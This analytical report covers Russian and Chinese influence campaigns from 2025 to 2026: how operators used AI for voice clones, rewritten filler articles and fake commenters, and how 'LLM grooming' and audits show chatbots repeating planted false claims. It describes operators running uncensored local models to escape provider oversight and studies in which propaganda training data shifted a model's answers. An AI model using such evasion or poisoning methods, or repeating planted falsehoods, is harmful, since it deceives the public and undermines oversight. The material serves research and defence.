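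A week later, *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by MPR News, described fakes that used real people's names and pictures. One imitation newscast attacked Sherrod Brown, a Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, and attributed its allegations to a former intern, who said the claims were "completely made up". Another video showed a supposed former student of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas. The method closely resembled the fake accusation attributed to a former pupil of Brigitte Macron.

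Hany Farid, a Dartmouth College professor who analyses deepfakes, called the video about Brown a "fairly low-tech fake" with some signs of manipulation, but thought AI had probably generated the one about Talarico. Linvill thought Storm-1516 had probably made both videos because they resembled its earlier work and because accounts that shared them had previously shared its material. X removed the original posts, but copies remained online a week before the election, some with hundreds of shares.

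CISA, which had publicly identified Russian fakes in earlier elections, did not respond to the Associated Press's questions about the videos. Researchers and journalists did much of the work of publicly identifying the videos. In mid-October, sources had already described weaker cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners, according to *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Local officials, who would have to answer a false story about their own ballots, were among those losing federal help.

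None of this amounted to tampering with the vote. Himes said before the election that he had seen no sign that a foreign government had the ability or intention to interfere with voting itself. On election day, a security centre reported only limited threats (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*). A bomb threat briefly forced voters at one Ohio polling place to cast their ballots outdoors. In New York and Florida, equipment problems led to unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote. Because the malfunctions were real, these claims could spread without a staged video or a foreign sponsor.

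## What did AI-generated content do in these campaigns?

The EEAS counted 147 incidents involving AI, up from 41 a year earlier, which made up 27% of the total. The count covers any use of AI tools to make or spread content, including cloned voices, AI-translated articles and comments that a chatbot wrote for fake accounts. The EEAS does not break the count down by type of use or by country, so it is impossible to tell, for example, whether AI played a larger part in the attacks on Moldova than in those on France.

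The figure gives an incident in which AI drew one website logo the same weight as one in which AI made every video. It can also depend heavily on the analyst's judgement. Storm-1516's operators, for example, place many of their scandals on websites full of articles that an AI model has rewritten. A story told by a live actor can count as AI-related if analysts treat those articles as part of the incident, but may not if they look only at the planted story.

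### Rewriting the news

Much of the AI-generated content in these operations is filler that makes fake news sites look real. A visitor who finds only one article on the site of a supposed local newspaper will be suspicious, so the operators surround the planted story with ordinary news. CopyCop's operators take this news from real outlets and have a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rewrite it. They also use AI to invent journalists. Recorded Future (2024) found more than 1,000 fake author profiles on 120 of the network's sites.

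Language models also make it easy to try out new audiences. In July 2025 CopyCop's operators began publishing on a group of sites called "Truefact", which pose as a fact-checking organisation. According to Recorded Future, some of the sites publish in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which the network had not used before. Operators can now run sites in languages they do not speak, although they may not notice when the text makes no sense.

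Paperwall, a China-aligned network of fake news sites, added 108 domains aimed at 40 new countries, with content in 15 new languages. It often republished articles within hours of the originals, in poor translations that sometimes still contained scraps of the source text. The EEAS considers this a sign of automation but found no clear evidence of language models, and older translation software could have produced similar text.

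*Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., *PNAS Nexus*, 2025) examines DCWeekly, a site in Dougan's network that began using AI in September 2023. After the change, the site published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment using articles from both periods, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones.

The site produced more without becoming less persuasive, which is useful to an operator. But a before-and-after comparison of one site cannot rule out other causes, such as a bigger budget in the same months. The survey also measured what people thought of articles researchers showed them, but most people never come across such a site on their own.

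### The models behind CopyCop

Companies that sell access to AI models can see what customers ask for and can close their accounts. CopyCop's operators have probably avoided this oversight by running models on their own servers. Llama, a family of models from the American company Meta, suits this purpose because anyone can download it. Other developers have published "uncensored" versions altered to refuse fewer requests.

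Some of the evidence comes from Dougan, who complained at a round table in Moscow in January 2025 that no good models existed for promoting Russian news. He said new ones should learn "from the Russian perspective". He also said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to retrain Western models on, and he mentioned an uncensored version of Llama.

Recorded Future found technical traces that fit this account. During an interview with French television, Dougan showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running language models on a user's own computer. A web address linked to his projects hosted a login page for Open WebUI, a chat interface often used with such models. The *Washington Post* and the US Treasury had already reported that the GRU paid for his AI servers.

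The evidence that Dougan runs some local model is much firmer than the evidence for any particular one. In February 2025, an article on a fake American site still contained model output that gave January 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff. Recorded Future matched this to a small Llama model with a March 2023 cutoff, then named its two most popular uncensored versions as likely candidates. The dates differ by two months, and model output is often wrong about the model's own cutoff. Popularity is also weak evidence for which version he used.

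Removing a language model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and CopyCop's operators seem to have run into this problem. They wanted each rewritten article in JSON, a structured format that a website can load automatically. In some cases the model instead produced a message that the text was unclear and more context was needed, and the site published that message as an article. In June 2025, an "exclusive" about a huge Russian attack on Ukraine ended with a generated note that "the tone is objective and factual".

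The *PNAS Nexus* survey tested texts from 2023. Meta did not release Llama 3 until 2024, so a different model must have written those texts, and the survey's result may not apply to CopyCop's later articles.

### Falsos Amigos

The clearest Chinese example is Falsos Amigos ("false friends"), the network of websites that passes off CGTN's articles as its own. *Falsos Amigos*, a report by the American social media analysis company Graphika, describes 11 web domains and 16 accounts on five platforms. Ten of the domains were active and posed as independent news outlets in English, French, Spanish or Vietnamese.

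When CGTN published an article in English, the network's English-language sites carried an AI-written summary of it, and the other sites usually carried a translation. On 25 June 2025, all ten sites published their versions of one article at 8.30 p.m. GMT, the same time as CGTN's original. Copying the article from CGTN's website would have taken at least a few minutes, so the operators may have received the text in advance, or their software may have copied the original's time stamp along with the article.

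AI also adapted the articles for different readers. Some ended with a line about "young global citizens and business innovators" and others with one about young professionals in South and Southeast Asia. The source code of four sites mentioned DALL-E, an image generator made by OpenAI, and contained parts of the instructions for the sites' logos. One instruction specified an audience of "children aged 8-16".

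The articles' origin was poorly hidden. Every article had a box at the bottom linking to the CGTN original, and some pictures showed CGTN's logo. A reader who scrolled to the end could find the source, but someone who saw only the headline on Facebook probably would not.

The active Facebook pages had between 3,000 and 6,000 followers each, but most posts received almost no likes, comments or shares. One page's first posts, in March and early April 2025, collected thousands of likes, but by the last week of April each new post was getting one like. Graphika saw this as a sign that the early posts had been artificially amplified.

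Graphika could not establish who ran the network, but thought the operators were very likely in China. AI disguised the wording of the articles, but one domain's security certificate still named a state-owned company that CGTN had helped to found. A French government agency later built on Graphika's work and identified 13 fake news sites that CGTN managed, according to Domino Theory's *France identifies network of fake news sites managed by Chinese state media*.

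### Overload speeds up

Operation Overload grew quickly as AI tools became easier to use. CheckFirst's June 2025 report *Operation Overload*, written with the research group Reset Tech, describes nearly 600 pieces of false content and more than 700 emails sent to newsrooms and fact-checkers since September 2024. The operators used the identities of over 180 people and institutions.

*A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, a *WIRED* article about the research, reprinted by Reader Supported News, gives the exact count as 587 pieces in eight months, most made with the help of AI. The researchers had counted 230 in the year to June 2024, so the monthly average rose from about 19 pieces to about 73.

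The researchers attribute much of the increase to free consumer AI tools and found no need to assume that the operators had built their own. The operators also tell the same story in several formats, which the researchers call "content amalgamation". A false claim can quickly become a news video, a forged headline and a picture, and each appears to confirm the others.

AI is a plausible cause of the growth, but probably not the only one. The operators also added platforms, and researchers who had followed the campaign for two years knew better where to look. Hiring more people could also have contributed.

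### Real footage with a false voice

Overload's most characteristic use of AI is voice cloning. The operators start with a genuine video of a professor, journalist or police officer. They use software to clone the speaker's voice from a recording and read out their script, then put the new audio over the real footage. This is much easier than inventing a whole person, because the face, the office and the university logo are all genuine.

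In one case, Reader Supported News reports, the operators altered a video from a university's official YouTube channel in which the French academic Isabelle Bourdon talked about a research prize. In their version, she appeared to talk about the German election.

*Stolen voices* (2025), a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, examined 135 pieces of Overload content posted on X between January and March 2025. About 40% of the videos combined apparently real footage with AI-generated audio. The operators cloned academics' voices roughly four times as often as those of people from other fields. ISD suggests that academics are useful because viewers respect their expertise but rarely know what they sound like.

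The other videos often needed no voice cloning. The operators could add a broadcaster's logo and a false caption to a clip, and they used the branding of Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, in 15 videos. They also invented warnings of attacks on German polling stations and attributed them to intelligence services, including Germany's BND, the CIA and Mossad. Such warnings get their force from the agency's name, which anyone with basic editing software can add.

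ISD found the videos by searching for narratives and countries that Russian operations often target, and X had removed some posts before ISD could record them. The 40% figure therefore describes the videos ISD found well, but it is only a rough estimate for Overload's whole output, much of which appeared on Telegram.

### Faces and presenters

Changing a face is harder than changing a voice because viewers notice when the lips do not match the words. Storm-1516 often avoids this by filming an actor and replacing the actor's face with someone else's, as in the false accusation attributed to a former pupil of Brigitte Macron.

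AI lets the operators reuse a format that works, changing the apparent victim's face and nationality while keeping the script almost unchanged. In April 2025, a video that Recorded Future considers a likely deepfake showed a supposed 16-year-old called Narine, who accused Armenia's prime minister of sexual abuse. In July, a similar video showed a 25-year-old called Arpine, who accused Armenian security officers of the same crime. The stories about Habeck and the Macrons also relied on a supposed victim speaking to the camera, who was either young or had been young at the time of the alleged offence.

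In 2023, Spamouflage accounts shared videos with AI-generated newsreaders, almost certainly made with software from the British company Synthesia. *Cheap Tricks*, a Graphika review (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), describes presenters whose lips and bodies moved out of sync and whose scripts were full of grammatical errors. By 2025 the operation had moved on to impersonating real dissidents, which is potentially more harmful than inventing a newsreader.

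### Pictures

AI-generated pictures often illustrate claims that no real photograph supports. Reader Supported News reports that researchers studying Overload ran several pictures through an image-analysis tool, which gave a 99% probability that they were made with Flux, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs. Some appeared to show Muslim migrants rioting and setting fires in Berlin and Paris. Such pictures are useful to an operator even without a detailed false story, because they illustrate a fear that already exists.

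Debunk.org, an organisation that investigates disinformation, received 339 of the emails that Overload sent to fact-checkers and examined the attached pictures and videos with forensic software. Its *AI-powered propaganda* reports that over 80% of the visual material was disinformation and that more than half was altered or AI-generated. The second figure combines altered and AI-generated material, which should be counted separately because a picture can be altered without AI, for example by pasting a false headline onto a newspaper's front page.

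Cartoons are less of a problem for the operators because viewers don't expect them to look real. During the Moldovan campaign, accounts linked to Operation Undercut, another Russia-aligned operation, used AI cartoons to portray Maia Sandu and her party as corrupt. An image generator can produce a new cartoon in the same style every few minutes. Viewers who recognise a cartoon as AI-made may still accept its accusation.

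### Comments from nobody

In June 2025 OpenAI exposed an operation, probably from China, that it called "Sneer Review". Its operators used ChatGPT to write short posts and the comments underneath them in English, Chinese and Urdu. A fake account could then appear to have started a discussion that other people joined.

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy later found accounts on X that worked in the same way, though some supported China and others attacked it. Other campaigns backed Russia, the Iranian opposition or India's ruling party. The researchers concluded that a commercial company was probably serving several clients. The bot network that boosted both Overload and Spamouflage suggests a similar market.

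OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes a set of banned ChatGPT accounts, probably of Russian origin, that generated German-language content about the 2025 election. Such reports contain evidence that outside investigators rarely have, because OpenAI can read its users' prompts. In a separate job fraud case, for instance, it could see the detailed instructions and automated loops the operators used to mass-produce false CVs.

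OpenAI can monitor only the use of its own products. In 2026 the company reported that a user connected to Chinese law enforcement had tried to use its model to plan covert influence operations. In at least one case the model refused, and the user and others turned to different AI tools, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Intelligence Report Identifies New Tactics in AI-Enhanced Scams*. A refusal or a ban can delay an operator and reveal a plan, but it won't stop someone who has access to another company's model. OpenAI would also be unable to see how a model on Dougan's own server was used.

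AI has not replaced paid people in these campaigns. In Moldova, for example, Ilan Shor's recruits were real people with real phones, which made them harder for platforms to detect than bots, and they could also go to demonstrations.

### How investigators recognise AI

Investigators usually detect AI through the operators' mistakes. Some signs are close to proof, while others only raise a suspicion:

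| Sign | Example | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| A model's reply left in the text | A CopyCop article that gives the model's knowledge limit | A language model almost certainly handled the article |
| A prompt in a file name or source code | The logos of Falsos Amigos | An image generator very probably made that picture |
| The original recording | The university video of Isabelle Bourdon | Somebody changed what she said, by whatever means |
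| The verdict of an image-analysis tool | Overload's pictures of riots | A probability, which depends on how accurate the tool is |
| Style and timing | Flowery phrases and many articles at once | Some automation is likely, but not necessarily a language model |

Careful operators can avoid most of these signs by deleting a model's closing remark, renaming a picture file or asking for plainer prose. Finding the original recording helps however good the fake is, but only if the operators took footage from a public source.

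Investigators can prove AI use most easily when it is done badly, so a collection of proven cases will contain too many clumsy ones. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy's review of nine documented operations concludes that AI has made campaigns faster and larger but not more sophisticated. Such a review might not include an operation that used excellent AI-written posts and made no errors.

Investigators can identify some operations without relying on poor AI content to give them away. They trace CopyCop's sites through domain registrations and shared servers, and they recognise much of Overload's output by how groups of accounts post and reshare it. When most of the AI content from these operations looks poor, the way investigators searched is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

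### What people still did

Storm-1516, the most successful Russian operation, continued to rely heavily on people. Its staged confessions, polling-station footage and shredded ballots all needed someone to appear on camera or to film. According to the EEAS, the operation also began using outside contributors in 2025 for some of the content on its websites.

The operators also kept paying influencers and news sites, even though a language model could have written the posts and articles for almost nothing. They were paying for an influencer's followers or a newspaper's name, which AI cannot generate.

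ISD, citing VIGINUM, reports that Overload's operators appear to have bought X accounts from a company called WebMasterMarket. Bots then supplied most of each post's likes and shares within a single minute, shortly after it went online. A simple script can automate this without a language model or an image generator.

Operators can also use AI to hide an actor's identity. Fact-checkers exposed Storm-1516's supposed Cartier employee by identifying the performer, which is much harder to do when operators have replaced the performer's face. The actor still provides natural gestures and timing, which are difficult to generate. The number of incidents "involving AI" is therefore a poor guide to how many people an operation employs.

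### "Fully embedded" and mostly poor

The EEAS says Russian and Chinese actors have "fully embedded" AI in their operations. But it also says that much of the AI-generated material in 2025 was of low quality, because the operators preferred quantity, and that it had limited impact.

An operation can use AI routinely and still produce little of value with it. The claim that AI use was routine is well supported for the main operations, since CopyCop, Overload, RRN, Spamouflage and Falsos Amigos all used it for everyday work. But the claim is too strong for the whole sample, in which analysts recorded no AI in nearly three quarters of the incidents. Even if they missed many cases, official statements, genuine footage with false captions and ordinary forgeries remained a large part of the activity.

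The explanation for the limited impact is less convincing. The EEAS says engagement was low because an average viewer could easily recognise the AI videos used by Storm-1516 and Overload as fake. But the same report says Storm-1516 was the only operation able to generate organic engagement, with its content reaching between 5,000 and four million views. The clumsy video attributed to Brigitte Macron's former pupil was part of that operation.

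Other investigators also disagree about how much engagement CopyCop attracts. Recorded Future finds that its targeted stories regularly attract high organic engagement. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe engagement with its posts as minimal, although they also cite VIGINUM's finding that the operation had achieved very high visibility.

The filler consisted of thousands of AI-written articles that almost nobody read, published to make a website look real. The planted scandals that reached millions depended on a shocking accusation and on influencers with large followings. The operation would look like a failure if all its content were averaged, and far more successful than it usually was if only its biggest stories were counted.

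Overload's record also suggests that how a video is distributed matters more than how polished it is. In ISD's sample, only the false video about USAID and Hollywood stars gained substantial organic engagement on X. It reached more than 4.2 million views after prominent accounts outside the operation shared it. Similar material did poorly when only the operation's own accounts promoted it. On TikTok, Reader Supported News reports, just 13 accounts drew three million views with Overload's videos before the platform demoted them.

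Better AI could make a video more convincing to the people who see it, but the operators would still need a popular account or a platform's recommendation system to show it to them. Cheap production lets the operators keep trying. If one video in 135 reaches a large audience, making 1,000 gives them more chances, even if the quality stays the same.

### Did the quality rise in 2026?

In 2023 researchers from Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford predicted that language models would make influence operations larger, cheaper, more persuasive and harder to discover. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy concluded in their review that, by November 2025, the predictions about size and cost had held up much better than those about persuasiveness and detection. They also had seen no compelling evidence of the large, personally tailored campaigns described in the GoLaxy documents.

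The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In March the EEAS wrote that videos impersonating particular people were becoming more sophisticated and credible, but it published no test of how many viewers they fooled. Hany Farid assessed two fakes from the American midterm campaign and judged one to be low-tech and the other probably AI-generated. Two videos from one operation in one month are too few to establish a trend, but they show that its operators still used crude methods when these were good enough.

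DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes more than two dozen channels with synthetic presenters, automated narration and AI-generated pictures. The channels imitated news reports and sometimes included invented events. Together they had close to two million subscribers. DFRLab calls the videos "AI slop", meaning low-quality material made to collect views.

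Nothing in the findings links these channels to a state or to attempted political interference, so they should not count as foreign manipulation. But their view counts are some evidence against the idea that people ignore AI content because it looks poorly made. Bots can inflate these counts, and a few seconds of watching may count as a view. Still, if even a small part of the two billion views came from real people, many people were willing to watch poor AI news when YouTube showed it to them.

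Shadow Play, an older Chinese operation, used at least 30 YouTube channels, AI voices and thousands of video essays, and gained about 120 million views. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found little sign of a real audience, because some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. To find out whether the newer channels did better, investigators would need YouTube's data on how long people watched and how they found the videos.

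## Did the campaigns reach the answers of AI chatbots?

Portal Kombat's websites publish an enormous amount but have very few readers. One of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with about 14.4 million for RT's main site, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit organisation, suggested that the network's operators were flooding the web with content so that AI chatbots would absorb or cite it, a tactic it called *LLM grooming*.

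The EEAS report says only that Portal Kombat is "suspected" of grooming, but Kallas's foreword presents grooming as something operators are already doing. The suspicion rests largely on the network's huge output and tiny audience, which could have other causes. Automatic republishing costs little, and a contractor may want big numbers to show a client. At the Moscow round table in January 2025, John Mark Dougan stated the aim openly, saying that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI", but he runs CopyCop's sites, not Portal Kombat's.

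### Two routes into an answer

Propaganda can get into a chatbot's answer through training data or through a web search. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it copied from the web. If many pages repeat a claim, a model may learn it and reproduce it without any link to a source. Training data is a slow route, because a page published today can only affect models trained afterwards.

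Many chatbots also search the web when a user asks a question, a step called retrieval. The software sends a query to a search engine and passes some of the results to the model, which uses them to write an answer, usually with links. A false article can appear in an answer soon after it is published, but only if the search finds it.

A link to a Portal Kombat site suggests that a chatbot retrieved the material from the web, as does a false claim too recent to have been in its training data. One chatbot that NewsGuard tested for its March 2025 audit cited a Portal Kombat article dated 20 February. A false answer without a link could have come from either retrieval or training data. According to the EEAS, Portal Kombat's suspected aim is to influence training data, but the main chatbot tests mostly involved systems that could search the web, so they are better evidence about retrieval than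 about training data.

### Propaganda in the training data

The strongest evidence on training concerns China. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues compared a large open collection of training text with media that the Chinese state scripts or curates. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part. They then trained Llama 2, an older open model, further on such media. After as few as 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese.

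This shows that a fairly small amount of propaganda can change a model's answers. However, extra training on propaganda alone affects a model much more than the same documents scattered through a huge general collection. The Chinese state also controls most of what domestic media publish in Chinese, while Portal Kombat's French and German articles compete with a free press. Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries and found that models favoured governments more in the languages of countries with little media freedom. Where the press was free, answers in the local language differed little from those in English.

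Training collections include pages from Russian state media. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted 8.26 million English-language pages from Russian state outlets in one widely used web collection. Only US state outlets had more. But state media from all countries made up just 0.19% of the English pages collected in 2025. The count covers only recognised state outlets, so it does not measure Portal Kombat's presence.

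Portal Kombat's claims may also reach chatbots indirectly, through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia pages often cite the network's sites. Developers commonly train models on Wikipedia, but a footnote passes on a false claim only if an editor has repeated the claim in the text. None of these studies measures how much a commercial model has learned from Portal Kombat, so it remains plausible but unproven that the network has influenced chatbots through their training data.

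### NewsGuard's 33%

For its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, on 15 false claims that Portal Kombat had spread. It gave each chatbot three prompts per claim: an "innocent" one that asked about the claim neutrally, a "leading" one that assumed it was true, and a "malign" one meant to elicit misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 151 (33.55%) repeated the false claim, 217 debunked it and 82 did neither.

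The questions were designed to be difficult, so the 33% is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users see Russian propaganda. It also doesn't show that Portal Kombat caused all the errors. Only 56 answers linked to one of the network's false stories, so at least 95 of the 151 false answers had no such link. Two of the chatbots never cited sources, which may explain some of the missing links. Other chatbots may have found the same claims in the Russian state media and social media posts that Portal Kombat copies.

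Several of the claims concerned the United States. When NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that he had. Four chatbots repeated a Storm-1516 story that fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump.

### Why another test found only 5%

On 22 April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question in English in eight separate sessions, four in Manchester and four in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited Portal Kombat (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, October 2025).

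They attribute the citations to *data voids*, which are topics on which a search finds few reliable sources. A search about whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine finds plenty of good reporting, but a search about a specific secret laboratory in Armenia may find little except the site that spread the story.

Copilot, which produced 28 of the 34 citations, shows how much the choice of questions matters:

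| Type of question | Copilot's answers | Answers citing Portal Kombat |
|---|---|---|
| Three about well-known, widely debunked claims | 24 | 0 (0%) |
| Five taken from NewsGuard's audit | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| Five about very specific claims in Portal Kombat articles | 40 | 20 (50%) |

On the same day, Copilot's citation rate ranged from 0% to 50% depending on the type of question. If a test contained nine questions of the type with the 0% rate for every one of the type with the 50% rate, Copilot's overall rate would be about 5%. A researcher could therefore get almost any result between 0% and 50% by changing the mix of questions.

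Obscure questions do not fully explain why NewsGuard found so many more false answers, because ten of the 13 questions in the later test were also obscure. The wording probably mattered too. Alyukov and colleagues asked *whether* Zelensky had banned Truth Social, while NewsGuard had asked *why* he had banned it. They also tested fewer chatbots, and by April the chatbots could have found NewsGuard's debunkings online. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a warning.

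False answers and Portal Kombat citations are separate problems. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers but never cited the network. Of the 34 answers that did cite it, only four used the link to support a false claim. Another ten said there were "conflicting reports", which gives an invented story more credit than it deserves.

The sample was also effectively smaller than 416 answers, because it consisted of 52 combinations of chatbot and question, each repeated in eight sessions. All the citations of the network came from five of those combinations. In three of the five, Copilot cited it in every session.

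The references could reflect both information gaps and manipulation, although the study's subtitle says they reflect "information gaps, not manipulation". An operator who floods the web is most likely to succeed where little other material exists. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Portal Kombat copies pro-Kremlin material on all subjects and does not concentrate on gaps. This is evidence against deliberate targeting, but a network can fill a gap without targeting it. The evidence is stronger for the practical finding that people who ask ordinary questions are unlikely to get an answer based on Portal Kombat.

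### French, German and the missing Romanian

In October 2025, ISD, the research organisation that studied Overload's cloned voices, ran a broader test on ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. It asked each chatbot 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in each of five languages, which produced 300 answers. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports that about 18% of the answers cited at least one source attributed to the Russian state, including RT and sites linked to Russian intelligence services.

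Here too, the rate varied clearly with the wording, from 11% for neutral questions to 18% for biased ones and 24% for those that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. French and German had the lowest rates, with nine answers out of 60 each, while Spanish and Italian had 12 each, but a difference of three is too small to mean much with so few answers.

These percentages measure citations, not false statements, and an answer may cite the Russian foreign ministry only to report Russia's position. But some sources were more troubling. DeepSeek cited the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which had spread false stories before the German election. ChatGPT's answer to a German request for a list of Ukrainian war crimes relied partly on an RT article republished by an Azerbaijani site. A filter that blocked only RT's own address would miss that copy.

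Only two links in the whole test led to Portal Kombat. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) likewise found that four chatbots mostly cited credible sources. They cited about 28,700 sources across all topics. Around 130 of these were disinformation sources about Russia and Ukraine, and roughly three quarters of those had ties to Russian propaganda outlets such as Portal Kombat.

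*AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots in seven languages and found more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English. In Russian and Chinese, chatbots repeated a false claim or failed to answer more than half the time. The Russian result is relevant to Moldova, where many people use the language. Neither the April test nor ISD's included Romanian, so neither shows what answers most Moldovans would get in their own language.

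### More answers, more errors

NewsGuard's regular audits cover false news claims from many sources, so their results cannot measure Portal Kombat's influence. They do show how chatbots changed as developers gave them access to the web. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) give the figures for the two months before:

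| Audit | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The debunking figures for the two Augusts are calculated by subtracting the other columns from the total. They show that correct answers increased as well as errors, which had nearly doubled, because chatbots had stopped declining to answer and some of the new answers were right. Excluding refusals, the error rate rose from 26% to 35%, a smaller but still substantial increase. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) likewise reports that web access and fewer refusals made chatbots more accurate on some questions but led them to spread falsehoods on others.

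The jump from 20% in July to 35% in August is too sudden to reflect a steady trend. Each audit uses new claims, and some are harder than others. In June, six of 11 chatbots wrongly said flight data showed that China had sent military aid to Iran by cargo plane. Established newspapers, including *The Telegraph*, had published the claim, so misleading the chatbots required neither a data void nor a covert network.

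In August, according to The Decoder, NewsGuard also asked chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep", a claim spread by Storm-1516. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that in January 2026 newer models, including ChatGPT-5.2, still repeated false claims in more than 28% of answers.

### Chatbots against search engines

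NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a mid-July 2026 test of six chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. NewsGuard asked each one two English questions, one neutral and one leading, about each of 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran.

On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. They failed to challenge a false story less often than search engines did. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as the search engines linked to them. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the stories most of the time.

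A pro-Russian network spread a video that imitated the French magazine *Le Point* and claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed illegally. Meta AI then attributed the story to *Le Point* and did not add until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

The results also support the data-void explanation for newer models. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR that AI tools make more errors where there are many dubious sources and few reliable ones. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checks in the training data can greatly improve the answers. Fact-checkers can therefore affect chatbots through both routes, even if few people read their articles.

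### What the developers changed

Google told NPR that the test questions were rare and unrepresentative, and that many of the supposed failures contained useful context, but it had updated some of the answers. Microsoft's search engine stopped showing AI summaries for the failed questions NPR had sent the company. Such fixes help with known stories, but operators can quickly invent new ones.

Meta said it filtered training data and trained its models for safety, but it did not say whether the filter removed Russian propaganda. The developers of TildeOpen, a language model meant to represent languages more equally, removed domains under EU sanctions and Portal Kombat's sites from its training data, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). They believed nobody had taken such an approach to training a language model before.

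Blocking Portal Kombat's web addresses would reduce direct citations by chatbots, but its operators keep registering new addresses, and the original stories remain available elsewhere. Meanwhile, some reliable sources are disappearing from training data. Li and colleagues found that government-controlled outlets supplied 93% of the English state-media pages collected in 2025, up from 39% in 2013. The latest increase came mainly because independent public broadcasters had blocked the crawlers that collect the text.

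## Did the campaigns change opinions or votes?

The investigations of 2025 contain no good evidence that foreign operations changed an election result or moved public opinion in France, Moldova, Germany or the United States. This does not prove that the operations had no effect, because investigators mostly measured what the operators published and how often it appeared on screens, neither of which shows what people came to believe.

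### Output, views, engagement and belief

Public discussion often confuses four things, which Operation Overload's activity in the first quarter of 2025 helps to separate:

| Measure | What it counts | Overload, January to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Content the operators publish | At least 135 items |
| Views | Times a platform displays an item | Millions for one video |
| Organic engagement | Reactions from real people outside the operation | Substantial for that one video, little for the rest |
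| Change in belief or behaviour | What people think or do differently afterwards | Not measured |

The first three rows draw on ISD (2025). CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference*, a study for a British security research centre, similarly distinguishes between effort, exposure and effect. It concludes that there is not yet an adequate method for estimating the effect, and that the marketing figures in most reporting on covert operations are "highly limited and likely misleading". Governments can therefore overestimate the harm as easily as underestimate it.

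Views are especially easy to misread because anyone can buy them. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia, examined the market for fake engagement. One campaign cost €252 and generated 206,234 views, 200 likes and 17,442 fake comments, so the views cost at most €1.22 per thousand. Someone who saw the view count and the busy comment section would think the post had succeeded, and few people would notice the suspicious ratio of 87 comments to every like.

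At that price, the 3.9 million TikTok views of the "Jens Menke" videos before the German election would have cost less than €5,000. Researchers suspected artificial boosting, but nobody has shown that anyone bought the views.

### How far the stories travelled

Most of the operations that the EEAS tracked in 2025 failed to generate meaningful organic engagement. Even RRN, with its invented news brands, very rarely drew even a slight response from real users. Storm-1516 was the exception, with content that the EEAS says reached "between 5,000 and 4 million views" on average. This is presumably the usual range for a single item, but it is too wide to show how many views a typical story received.

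The French figures are higher. According to the SGDSN, Storm-1516's stories regularly reached several million views on X, and sometimes tens of millions. A false accusation of sexual assault against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president in 2024, passed five million views in less than a day. The SGDSN added up the views of all the posts about a story, while the EEAS seems to have counted each item separately.

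Individual cases in the four countries show how much depends on what somebody counted:

| Target | False story or video | Reported views |
|---|---|---|
| France | Macron had an affair with a man who later died of AIDS | 14.6 million for the claim as a whole |
| Moldova | A fabricated story about Maia Sandu | At least 2.3 million for one post on X |
| Germany | The most successful "Jens Menke" video | 1.7 million on TikTok |
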